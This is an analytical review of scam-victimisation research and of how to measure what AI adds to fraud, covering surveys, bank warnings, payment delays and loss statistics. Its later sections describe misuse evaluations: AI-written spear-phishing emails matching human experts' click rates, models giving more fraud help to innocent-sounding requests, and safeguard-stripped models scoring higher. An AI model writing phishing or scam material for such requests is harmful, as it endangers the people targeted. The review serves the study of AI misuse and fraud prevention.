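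The findings don't show that verifying a story, for example by phoning the bank, makes anyone less safe. The attempts that people described had all failed, so the losses came from other frauds in the same year. The researchers also counted people as having verified the story only if they had not mentioned knowledge. The comparison is therefore mostly between people who recognised a fraud and people who didn't, and the second group would be expected to lose money more often.

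Much of this knowledge is about what fraudsters ask for. Someone who knows that the tax office doesn't threaten arrest by phone or take payment in gift cards can recognize the fraud however fluent the caller is. But this knowledge only helps against one story, and a fraudster can switch to another.

### The feeling that something was wrong

The most common reason near-victims gave for avoiding a loss, a feeling that something was not right, is also the vaguest. A demand for gift cards, a foreign accent or a clumsy sentence could cause that feeling. If clumsy language caused much of it, language models could remove a protection that the survey does not list by name.

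The Dutch answers are ambiguous in the same way. Junger and colleagues counted typing errors, poor style and foreign accents as fraud knowledge, along with knowing that a bank never asks for details by email. These language cues could therefore account for a small or large part of the 69%.

Misspellings came up in the American survey only as advice after the fact. DeLiema and colleagues asked people who had been suspicious but carried on anyway what would have helped them avoid engaging. Some suggested looking for misspelled words or a false email address, while others suggested researching the seller, talking to someone or comparing prices on other websites. Since these people had ignored their own suspicions, another warning sign might not have stopped them.

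Spelling can't have mattered in many of the cases, because scams most often began with a phone call or voicemail (553 reports). Email came second, with 340.

It is also unclear whether people who avoided losing money were more likely than victims to have felt uneasy. The researchers did not ask victims what had prevented a loss, since nothing had, but they could have asked whether victims had felt that something was wrong. At least one had, and wrote, "I suspected it was a scam very early on". If most victims felt the same and paid anyway, the feeling did little to protect anyone.

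The Dutch survey did question both victims and people who had avoided a fraud. Of 958 people who had avoided one, 859 (90%) said what they had noticed that wasn't right, whereas most victims had noticed nothing. This is weaker evidence for the value of noticing than it looks, because the question almost guarantees a high figure. People can describe a failed fraud only if they realised that it was one, so someone who ignored a fraudulent message because it didn't interest them would not be in the 90%. The two groups also faced different frauds. Phishing was the most common attempt that people had avoided, while most of the victims who explained how their loss could have been prevented had lost money while shopping.

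Hindsight affects both victims and people who escaped. One victim told DeLiema and colleagues, "Looking back, it was so obvious that it was a scam". People who escaped may likewise credit their own judgement for what was partly luck. Three of the Dutch respondents said they had avoided a loss because a link didn't work, a payment didn't go through or they couldn't log in. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a 2026 review that DeLiema co-wrote, describes research on why some people are more susceptible as "just emerging". *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, an Association for Psychological Science article about the review, reports its call for researchers to study scams in real time.

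### Frauds with no odd message to notice

The type of scam mattered more than any protective factor DeLiema and colleagues measured. The last column of the table is the second column divided by the first.

| Type of scam | Engaged | Lost money | Lost money, as a share of those who engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchase | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Tech support | 64% | 32% | 50% |
| Employment | 81% | 25% | 31% |
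| Fake cheque or money order | 64% | 22% | 34% |
| Prize or lottery | 59% | 15% | 25% |
| Debt collection | 38% | 12% | 32% |
| Phishing | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| Tax collection | 15% | 3% | 20% |

Loss rates also varied with how the scam reached people. Of those who came across it on social media, 53% lost money, compared with 50% for websites, 13% for email, 12% for post and 11% for phone calls. Many of the website and social media cases were presumably fake shops, so the survey can't separate the effect of the channel from that of the type of scam.

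The representative Dutch sample shows the same pattern. Of 475 people who encountered online shopping fraud in 2020, 282 (59%) lost money. Of 558 who encountered phishing, 35 (6%) gave away login or bank details. Both rates are probably too high, because people forget most of the phishing emails they delete, and someone who decides against buying from a fake shop may never learn that it was fake.

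The difference is probably because the recipient of an email from a stranger can do nothing, and most people who reported phishing did nothing. A shopper has already decided to buy something and goes looking for it, so dealing with an unfamiliar seller is normal. The shopper receives no strange message and may discover the fraud only when the goods don't arrive.

Spotting clumsy language can't have been much protection against shopping fraud, because fraudsters can copy a fake shop's text and pictures from a real one, as phishers did from banks long before ChatGPT. A very low price is a better warning, and fraudsters can't remove it because it attracts the buyers. Among the 32 Dutch people who described avoiding a shopping fraud, 53% mentioned distrust and 41% knowledge of fraud. Only 6% had spotted a factual mistake, compared with 67% of those who avoided paying a false debt, probably because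 people know whether they owe money but know much less about a shop they have never used.

Protection in these cases has to come from reviews, safer payment methods and the platforms where shops advertise. Of the 140 Dutch shopping victims who thought someone could have prevented their loss, 34% said they should have looked for more information, typically reviews, and 20% mentioned safety rules, such as paying only after delivery. One victim said a shop's reviews were so bad that the bank could have known.

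### How people discover that someone lied

Research on everyday lies helps explain why careful attention to a message achieves so little. A 2002 study of recalled lies by Park and four colleagues, which Junger and colleagues cite, was the first of several to find that people detect lies mostly through outside information, such as what others tell them. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) reports that across four such studies, 82% of the clues had nothing to do with the liar's behaviour, and 17% did.

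One later study, Sánchez and Masip's *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (2020), had a different result. The researchers asked 70 students similar questions, and those who described one specific lie mentioned an average of 3.1 behavioural clues, such as avoiding eye contact or hesitating, and 1.8 clues from outside the conversation. The students had first been asked how they believed people can detect lies, which may have made them think of behaviour, but an earlier study that asked the questions in the same order found mostly outside clues. Counting clues may also mislead, because a student could list three nervous habits and one photograph when the photograph was what proved the lie.

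Behaviour may matter more for raising suspicion than for confirming it. In *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* (2018), people who described how they came to suspect a lie mentioned nonverbal behaviour more often than people who described discovering one. *How People Really Suspect Lies*, a re-examination of the same data, disputes that suspicion comes mainly from behaviour but agrees that behaviour plays a bigger part in suspicion than in discovery. Language tells, such as an awkward phrase, might work the same way. They would rarely prove a fraud, but they could prompt someone to check, as small oddities did for the IT experts Wash interviewed. If so, people would check less often without these tells, but their checks would work as well as before.

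Outside information also helps people judge whether someone is lying. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight experiments in which people judged correctly 57% of the time from the speaker's behaviour alone and 75% of the time when they also had outside information. In another experiment, people who saw only the speaker scored 51%, barely better than chance. Those who also knew whether the speaker had a reason to lie scored 76%, and those who knew this but did not see the speaker scored 97%. Watching the speaker seems to have distracted people from the better clue. Similarly, someone who studies the wording of an urgent request for money may think too little about who gains from the payment.

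Only 5.5% of the Dutch respondents who avoided a fraud had contacted someone else, and 4% had looked for information. This is consistent with the findings above, because people who recognise a familiar trick at once don't need to investigate it. The everyday lies had usually been believed for a while. Victims of long deceptions such as romance fraud have also believed the lie for some time, and they often learn the truth from an outside source as well.

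### Pressure, isolation and beliefs

Among people who engaged with a scammer, those who didn't discuss the offer with anyone were more likely to lose money, whether they chose not to or had nobody to discuss it with. People who lost money also scored slightly higher on a loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9, averaging 4.5 compared with 4.0 for those who didn't, though being defrauded might itself make people feel lonelier.

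Of those who lost money, 38% said they probably or certainly couldn't come up with $2,000 in an emergency, compared with 20% of the others. People short of money may be more tempted by a fake job offer or loan, but DeLiema and colleagues acknowledge that the scam may have caused some of the shortage.

People who lost money were more likely than other targeted people to say that the fraudster had seemed official and that they had been under time pressure. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), a survey of Indian university students, found that four of the 11 students who had met a job scam with time pressure paid, compared with none of the 26 who had met one without it. That difference would rarely arise by chance, but the true share who pay under pressure could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. Students who paid may also remember the pressure more vividly because it helps explain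 why they paid.

Beliefs might matter too. Before the 2019 survey, the researchers interviewed people about their experiences with fraud. The FINRA Foundation (2021), the education arm of a US financial industry regulator, later published an analysis of 17 of these interviews, with ten people who had lost money and seven who had not. The researchers identified four "mental frames", or habits of thinking about the world. People seemed more likely to lose money if they thought that

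- authorities must be obeyed
- wealth comes from chance opportunities that produce winners and losers
- asking questions makes a person look stupid
- the world is just and rewards the good

A pattern found in 17 interviews may not appear in the next 17, so these ideas needed a larger test. For *Exposed to Scams*, a new report that reuses an earlier report's title, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,087 American adults in October 2023, of whom 19% had lost money to a scam in the previous year. Obedience to authority made no difference. The researchers had already dropped the idea about looking stupid after a pilot study, where they measured it with a poorly suited scale of general confidence.

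Among the quarter of people who believed most strongly that one person's gain is another's loss, 25% had lost money to a scam, compared with 14% of the quarter who believed it least. The gap narrowed but remained after adjusting for age, income, gender and ethnicity, at 21% compared with 14%.

DeLiema and colleagues also count the idea about justice as a success, but the result was not what the interviews had suggested. People who strongly believed that the world was unfair were more likely to have lost money (again 21% against 14% after adjustment), but people who saw it as fair were not. The researchers acknowledge that the scam may have changed people's views, since losing money could make the world seem less fair. The interviews have not yet produced a reliable way to predict who will lose money.

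### Banks, shops and payment delays

A bank clerk or cashier can stop a payment even when the customer completely believes the fraudster. Among people in the 2019 survey who had engaged with a scammer, 20% said an organisation had stepped in or tried to, and 51% of that group avoided losing money.

About half of the people who had an intervention lost nothing, which DeLiema and colleagues call promising. But 57% of everyone who engaged lost nothing, which implies a figure of about 58% for people with no intervention, slightly better than for those who had one. This doesn't show that interventions fail, because they typically happen when someone is already at the counter with the money, while many of the others who lost nothing had dropped out much earlier. People who had an intervention should instead be compared with people who got as far as paying and met no obstacle, most of whom presumably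 lost their money. If everyone who had an intervention would otherwise have paid, the interventions saved half of them. If half would have changed their minds anyway, the interventions may have saved nobody.

Fraudsters prepare for the possibility that someone will intervene. DeLiema and colleagues describe scripts that tell targets to speak to no one and coach them on how to answer a cashier's questions. In the Dutch survey, only eight of the 934 people who avoided a fraud said that a bank or card company had stopped a transaction. The true number is probably higher, since a bank can block a fraudulent account without its customers knowing.

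When people pay by bank transfer through an app, no clerk is involved. In authorised push payment fraud, victims are tricked into making the transfer themselves. More than 180,000 people in the UK lose about £0.5 billion to it each year, an average of roughly £2,800, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025). Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse victims, which doesn't prevent the fraud but does spare some of them the loss.

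Banks mostly rely on warnings inside the app. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested several kinds in an online experiment with about 9,000 British adults. Participants used a mock banking app to deal with three payments: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent and showed signs of it. Participants earned more if they made the genuine payments and refused the fraudulent one.

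The comparison group saw warnings like those that banks already used. Adding messages about how much the person could lose reduced the share who fell for the fraud by 18%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the fraud came third, after two genuine payments. Prominent buttons for cancelling or postponing the payment, together with warnings that appeared mainly on suspicious payments, reduced the share by 81%. The buttons worked even better when the fraud came last.

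A real bank should expect less benefit from warnings than the experiment found. The software that flagged suspicious payments made no mistakes in one version of the experiment, and in the other its only mistakes were false alarms, whereas real software also misses frauds. One payment in three was fraudulent, far more than in ordinary life, so participants had good reason to take warnings seriously. Nobody was on the phone urging them to ignore the warnings, as often happens in real frauds.

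One argument for warning people about fewer payments is that customers learn to tap past warnings that are nearly always false. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and every payment carries a warning, 9,999 warnings in 10,000 are false. If software instead flags 1% of payments and catches 80% of the frauds, 0.8% of warnings are justified, which is still low but 80 times higher. The Payment Systems Regulator's report recommends this kind of targeting, partly because slowing genuine payments also has drawbacks. It also suggests that warnings may work better on the platform where the buyer finds the seller than later in the banking app.

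There is less evidence from real accounts. National Australia Bank (NAB) shows customers an alert when a payment looks out of character or raises other concerns. In November and December 2024, customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after an alert, according to NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments*. NAB (2024) earlier put the total for the first 15 months at more than A$100 million. These are the bank's own totals for all payments abandoned after an alert, so they probably include some genuine payments, and some customers may have paid the fraudster another way.

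Many customers are sceptical of fraud warnings and payment delays. In a British poll commissioned by the vendor Tunic Pay and reported by The Paypers, only 33% said they read fraud warnings before paying, and three-quarters thought that delaying payments for up to 72 hours was ineffective. The poll recorded opinions about delays rather than their effect, and people who dislike waiting may be quick to doubt that it helps.

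Park and colleagues' data on how quickly students discovered lies allow a rough estimate of how much delaying a payment could help. The students had discovered about 19% of the lies within an hour, 40% within a day and 60% within a week. If people discovered fraud at the same pace, a one-hour delay would achieve little, and a 72-hour delay would give between 40% and 60% of victims time to find out. This estimate is probably too high, because the students recalled only lies they eventually discovered, and the liars were mostly friends, partners and relatives, whose stories other people could contradict.

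A payment delay also works only if the victim hears from someone other than the fraudster before it ends. A victim who has been told to keep the payment secret may spend a three-day delay talking only to the fraudster. In romance-baiting, nothing may happen in that time to undo months of trust.

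## How to measure what AI adds to a fraud

Uplift is the difference between a fraudster's results with AI and the results they would have had without it. If half the people who receive an AI-written phishing email click on it, that half includes everyone who would have clicked on an ordinary one. The same experiment can give very different figures for uplift, depending on what the researchers subtract.

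### What a claim about uplift has to state

Anyone who claims that AI gives fraudsters uplift needs to state four things:

1. The outcome, such as clicks, passwords entered, money lost or hours of work saved.
2. The comparator, meaning what the fraudster would have used without AI. This could be bulk spam, a template copied from another gang, a web search or an expert's message.
3. The attacker. A fraudster who writes poor English has more to gain than a professional copywriter.
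4. What stays fixed. Comparing two messages sent to the same number of people leaves out any saving in cost. Comparing what a fraudster can do with the same money includes it.

AI companies publish policies describing when a model would become dangerous, and these often leave out some of the four. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' definitions for cyber attacks. Amazon's definition specifies both a comparator, other publicly available research and tools, and an attacker, someone moderately skilled. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift" and specifies neither. Only Meta's covers fraud. Its threshold is met when a model can automate a long scam, from building trust to moving the money, for much less than such services cost on the black market.

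Meta compares a model against a price, so a model could cross the threshold without deceiving anyone whom a human scammer would have failed to deceive. That would help the criminal, which is different from affecting the person targeted. Unlike a more convincing message, a cheaper one doesn't raise the risk to each person who receives it, but the fraudster can send more of them. If each message has a 1% chance of deceiving someone, a person who receives ten messages instead of one faces a risk of almost 10%.

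Total losses depend on how many fraudsters there are, how many people each one approaches, how often an approach succeeds and how much each victim loses. Trials that compare click rates are evidence only about how often an approach succeeds, and they usually stop well before the point where a victim would send money.

### One trial with several comparators

The trial in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, in which AI and human experts did equally well, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and collected their affiliations and fields of work. They then split the participants at random into four groups.

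One group received spam that the researchers had adapted from messages in their own inboxes, and another received an email written by phishing experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each of the third group's emails using a profile that AI had compiled from the web. The same system wrote the fourth group's emails, but the researchers corrected them where they saw a need. The click rates are shares of everyone who was sent an email, and the numbers of people are calculated from the published percentages. The costs are calculated from the researchers' estimates of the time each email took, the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, and small charges for web domains and AI.

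| Email | Clicked | Working time per email | Cost per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 12% (3 of 26) | 15 minutes | $0.57 |
| Human experts | 54% (13 of 24) | 30 minutes | $1.14 |
| AI | 54% (14 of 26) | 1 minute | $0.09 |
| AI with human help | 56% (14 of 25) | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $0.22 |

AI raised the click rate by 42 percentage points compared with spam (95% confidence interval 17 to 61). It achieved the same click rate as human experts, although with groups this small the true difference could be as much as 26 points in either direction. The right comparison depends on what the fraudster could do without AI. Someone who could only have sent spam would get far more clicks. Someone who could already write like an expert would get no more clicks per email, but would save 29 minutes on each.

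With a fixed budget, that saving lets a fraudster reach more people. Suppose a fraudster already has the software and has $100 to spend. At the costs in the table, an expert could write to 88 people and get about 48 clicks, while the AI could write to about 1,140 people and get about 615. AI therefore gets about 13 times as many clicks for the same money, though it adds none when the number of recipients is the same.

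The software itself is expensive, however. The researchers estimated that building it would take an engineer 260 hours, worth about $16,000. They calculated that it would pay for itself only after 2,800 to 46,000 emails, depending on how often a click produces money. Small-scale fraudsters might gain nothing unless somebody else built the software for them.

Both comparisons also have flaws. The researchers reworded the spam until email programs stopped blocking it, which made it milder than real spam. It also mentioned a seminar, which suited people at universities. Ordinary bulk spam would probably have drawn fewer clicks, making AI's advantage larger.

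The estimate overstates the cost of spam. It assumes fifteen minutes of work per email, which makes sense only if the spammer writes a new text for every recipient, whereas real spammers send one text to thousands. Without that labour, a spam email costs about a cent and each click about 9 cents, compared with 16 cents per click for the AI emails. But spam is cheaper per click only if at least 6% of recipients click, which seems unlikely for real bulk spam.

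The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, about a research project broad enough to suit many fields, while the AI researched each person. A formatting error also expanded the link in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. The researchers report that 72% of the people who got those emails clicked, which must be eight of the 11. Of the 13 people who got the email as designed, five (38%) clicked, about 15 points below the AI's 54%. Chance could easily produce such a gap between groups this small, but it makes the tie between AI and the experts, at 54% each, less certain than it looks.

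The choice of comparison group also changed the result at Braunschweig. The published advantage for tailored emails was almost threefold, but comparing similar people reduces it to about 1.8 times.

### A test with no comparator

In 2025 Reuters tested phishing emails written by chatbots on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. No comparison group received emails written by people, so the test can't show whether AI changed the click rate. The result is close to the 12% for adapted spam in the trial above, but the participants in the two studies were too different for the comparison to mean much.

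The test shows that chatbots would write emails capable of deceiving some older people, which is a reason to examine the chatbots' safeguards. Showing whether older people are in more danger than before would require a comparison with human-written emails and a larger test. If Reuters had split its volunteers into two groups of 54, and 11% had clicked on the human-written emails, it could have reliably detected a difference only if about three times as many people had clicked on the AI-written ones.

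### How much models help someone planning a fraud

Researchers can also assess how useful a model's answers would be to a criminal without testing them on targets. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They worked with police and policy experts on three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft.

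For each scenario, the researchers wrote a series of 12 requests covering a fraud from early planning to expanding it to more people. One version of the requests was openly criminal, and another asked for the same information in innocent-sounding terms. They put the requests to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, in over 20,000 tests. After checking scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against those of human experts, they used it to score every answer on two scales.

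| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no answer | Refusal or no answer |
| 2 | Generic information | What a basic web search would find |
| 3 | A draft that needs more work | Information better organised than manual research would produce |
| 4 | Material ready to use | Detailed guidance, including how to solve problems |
| 5 | A tool that works with human oversight | New insights or details that are hard to find |
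| 6 | A tool that works with almost no human direction | Predictions of future developments |

On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2, and 7.5% scored 4 or more. Mai and colleagues concluded that text models gave fraudsters relatively little help unless they tried hard to get around the safeguards.

Safeguards explain much of this. Two of the models had been retrained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more on actionability. One of them, a small version of Meta's Llama, had the highest predicted average actionability score for innocent-sounding requests, and larger or newer models did not generally score higher. Whether a model would help therefore seems to have mattered more than how capable it was. Models also gave more help when the request sounded innocent, although the average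 answer was still of limited use.

The weakest part of the evaluation is its comparison with web search. A score of 2 on information access means that a web search would have done as well, but nobody was asked to find the same information with a search engine. Mai and colleagues relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find, and they acknowledge that a real comparison would have been better. They also tested only text, although many reported frauds involve fake images or video.

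### Why little help can go with high click rates

A fraudster can get little useful information from a model and still send emails that half the recipients click on. Mai and colleagues measured the quality of answers to a criminal's questions and sent none of those answers to potential victims. The experiment with 101 people measured what recipients did, but its researchers already knew how to design a phishing email.

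Many fraudsters already know how to run their frauds but lack time or good English. The workers in scam compounds who used ChatGPT every day mostly wanted translations and better-worded replies, which a model can provide without explaining anything about fraud. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* notes that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. Safeguards that withhold criminal know-how may therefore do little to limit the help that fraudsters find most useful.

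The averages can also mislead, because a fraudster can use whichever model is most helpful. The results for the two models without safeguards are therefore more relevant than the 88.5% average across all 14 models and every type of request.

Uplift can also be small because the comparator is strong. If a web search produces scam scripts, a model that offers the same scripts adds little information. In the experiment with 101 people, the uplift looked large because the control group's spam was a weak comparator.

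### What a randomised trial of fraudsters would need

Researchers can measure how much AI helps criminals by giving it to some people and not others, then comparing what they achieve. The research organisation RAND did this for hacking in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND recruited 157 people of differing skill, gave AI tools to half of them, and had everyone attempt simulated multi-step attacks.

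Most differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest of the three attacks, AI raised the share who finished by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically skilled participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to ask again three or more times.

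Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so uplift in completion was close to zero. AI could still have helped people get much further without changing the number who finished.

The answer also went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can do programming tasks on its own, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. Someone with no hacking skill could now do what skilled people with a chatbot had failed to do in the trial. The evaluation by Mai and colleagues may also be out of date, since the newest models they tested date from 2025.

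A fraud version of the trial would need some volunteers to play fraudsters and others to play targets. The fraudsters should include people who write the targets' language badly. Half of the fraudsters would get a language model. The other half would get a search engine, translation software and old scam templates, since fraudsters had all of these before chatbots. A third group might be an AI working alone, given how quickly agents overtook the people in RAND's trial.

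Everyone playing a fraudster would have the same time and money. Researchers would count every message each person sent, because choosing only the best one would hide any increase in volume. Everyone would also write about the same topics, to avoid the mistake in several earlier trials, where the human and the model wrote about different things.

The targets would be volunteers who had agreed to some deception, and ideally they would lose something if deceived. Researchers might give each person £20 to keep, see whether anyone persuaded them to send it away, then explain the study and return the money. A harmless request, like the one involving the app in the week-long texting trial, would not test whether people could be persuaded to give up something of value.

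The number of writers would limit the trial more than the number of targets. In the university trial by Bethany and colleagues, click rates for three emails by one professional had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Suppose that emails by different writers vary as much, and that each writer sends one email to 100 people, of whom about 10% click. Chance in who clicks adds a little more variation, and the number of writers needed in each group is roughly:

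2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (9² + 3²) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference in click rates, in percentage points, that the researchers want to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of ten points would take 15 writers in each group. Detecting three points would take about 157 in each group, as many as took part in the whole RAND trial. Having writers cover the same topics would reduce the variation between emails, so fewer writers might be enough.

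### From a click to a loss

Even a perfect trial of click rates would not measure losses. For an email to cause a loss, it has to reach the inbox, and the recipient has to click and then enter a password or make a payment. If the fraudster gets only a password, someone must use it before the customer or bank notices, and the bank's checks must let the payment through.

The researchers who ran the trial with 101 people found no credible figure for how often a click turns into money. To estimate profits, they instead used a marketing figure, the share of a legitimate business's visitors who become customers. It ranges from 0.6% for estate agents to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%. For a fraudster using AI at the global average wage, the resulting profit ranges from $21 to $342 an hour. The click rate is the same throughout, so the 16-fold range comes entirely from the guess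 about how often a click turns into money.

Test emails provide some evidence about what people do after they click. Among university staff who clicked in the study by Hydari and colleagues, about 24% entered their login details. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, 44% did, whether a person or GPT-4 had written the email. Both figures are far above 7.9%, but people who give up a password don't always lose money. If 44% of people who click give up a password and only 2.35% lose money, about one stolen password in 19 leads to a loss.

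Twice as many clicks need not mean twice the losses. Suppose a fraudster sends an email impersonating a bank, 100,000 copies arrive, and using AI raises the click rate from 2% to 4%.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emails delivered | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People who click | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| People who enter a password | 800 | 1,600 |
| Accounts the gang tries to empty | 800 | 1,000 |
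| Payments that pass the bank's checks | 240 | 250 |
| Money lost, at £500 each | £120,000 | £125,000 |

The share of people who enter a password after clicking stays at 40%, in line with what Bethany and colleagues found. But the gang has enough helpers and mule accounts for only 1,000 attempts before customers change their passwords. The larger wave also makes the pattern easier to recognise, so the bank blocks 75% of payments instead of 70%. Losses rise by 4%.

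The overall change is the product of the changes at each step. Clicks double, the share of passwords the gang can use falls to 62.5%, and the share of payments that get through falls from 30% to 25%:

2 × 0.625 × (0.25 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 1.04

If neither of the later steps changed, losses would double along with clicks. They could more than double if AI also used the passwords or talked customers past a bank's warnings for the gang. The uplift in losses may therefore be smaller or larger than the uplift in clicks, and finding out which requires measuring the later steps.

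British figures suggest that fraud losses can fall while attempts rise. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, includes figures from the security company BioCatch, which counted 140% more phishing attempts at nine UK institutions in 2025. Yet losses from unauthorised remote banking, in which a criminal gets into somebody's account online, by phone or through an app, fell by 27%. BioCatch sells fraud detection, and part of the rise may reflect better detection. Phishing is also only one way into an account.

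Banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment. When a payment does get through, a refund can make the victim's loss smaller than the criminal's gain. In 2025 fraudsters took £576.4 million from customers of UK banks and payment firms through authorised payments, which victims made themselves. Banks and payment firms refunded £354.3 million, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, leaving victims about £222 million short. AI could therefore increase fraudsters' gains, while the change in victims' losses would depend on refund rules.

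### What official loss figures can show about AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses Americans reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 at a record $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Complaints rose 17% to just over a million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the 2024 total as 859,532. The FBI report also counts complaints that mention AI.

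| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all such complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of all such losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and similar frauds | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |
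| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

These figures almost certainly miss most uses of AI. Hao and colleagues estimated that by April 2025, AI models had written at least 14% of the business email compromise messages they studied, but only 0.5% of the complaints about that fraud mentioned AI. The emails and complaints are not directly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests few victims knew or thought to say that AI was involved. The FBI itself says many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI may be involved.

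The count may also include frauds committed without AI. It covers complaints that report "AI-related information", so it could include a complaint from someone who invested in a fake AI company, even if the fraudster wrote every message without AI.

Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,700 for all complaints. The difference is mainly due to the mix of crimes, not to AI doubling the loss from a fraud. Investment fraud, the type with the largest total losses, makes up 19% of the complaints that mention AI and 7% of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for all complaints.

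The FBI also did not record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine. Records that go back further can be hard to interpret. Complaints of phishing or spoofing from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Older people are very unlikely to have received eight times as much phishing in 2024 as in 2023, so much of the first increase probably reflects a change in how people reported it or how the FBI classified it.

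Reports to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, raise a similar problem. About 2.6 million people reported fraud to it in both 2023 and 2024, but the share who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Frauds might have become more convincing, people might have become less likely to report failed attempts, or fraudsters might have moved to types of fraud that succeed more often, such as fake shops. The totals don't show which of these happened, and all of them could have happened without AI.

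British losses are easier to compare over time. UK Finance sorts authorised fraud into eight types of scam, none of which shows whether the fraudster used AI. In four of them, the fraudster diverts a payment meant for someone else, for example by posing as a bank, a supplier or a boss. Losses from these four came to about £139 million in 2025, and three of the types had their lowest losses since 2020. Losses from the other four, which include investment, romance and shopping scams, rose by 35% to £437 million, with record losses in each type.

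These loss figures are weak evidence of what AI added, because banks also changed their defences. Losses from fake bosses and bank staff fell, though they should have risen if AI mainly helps fraudsters imitate people their targets trust. Losses from romance and investment scams reached a record, as one would expect if AI mainly helps with long conversations. UK Finance points out that checks on the account holder's name can expose a diverted payment, but do little when the victim means to pay the person running the scam. AI could therefore have made impersonation more convincing while better checks stopped more of the payments.

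Victims of romance and investment scams may take years to realise what has happened, and UK Finance records the loss only when somebody confirms the fraud. Some losses in the 2025 figures must therefore come from frauds that began before language models were good enough to help much. The reimbursement rules have also given victims a stronger reason to report authorised fraud since October 2024.

People still attributed the rise to AI. A statement in UK Finance's press release (2026) said that criminals were using advances such as AI to tailor scams and drive a surge in authorised fraud. City AM put AI in its headline and linked it to the finding that two-thirds of authorised fraud cases began online. But a scam can begin online without any AI, as many did before 2022.

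Losses from authorised fraud have continued to rise, reaching £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 2%.

Banks or police could learn more about what AI adds to fraud by examining the messages and recordings from a random sample of confirmed frauds each year and noting when the fraudster first made contact. They could then estimate the share of frauds that involved AI without relying on victims to notice it, although AI detectors make mistakes.

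The total lost to frauds that involved AI wouldn't measure uplift, the amount AI added, because some of the victims would have lost their money to a fraudster without AI. If AI played a part in frauds worth $5 billion, and the same fraudsters would have taken $4.5 billion without it, the uplift is $500 million.

Comparing countries could give a closer estimate of that figure. Language models should have helped foreign fraudsters most with languages that few of them could write, such as Dutch or Finnish, and least with English. If losses to frauds that rely on written messages rose faster in the Netherlands and Finland than in Britain after 2022, and banks' defences changed similarly in all three countries, the extra rise would be an estimate of what AI added.
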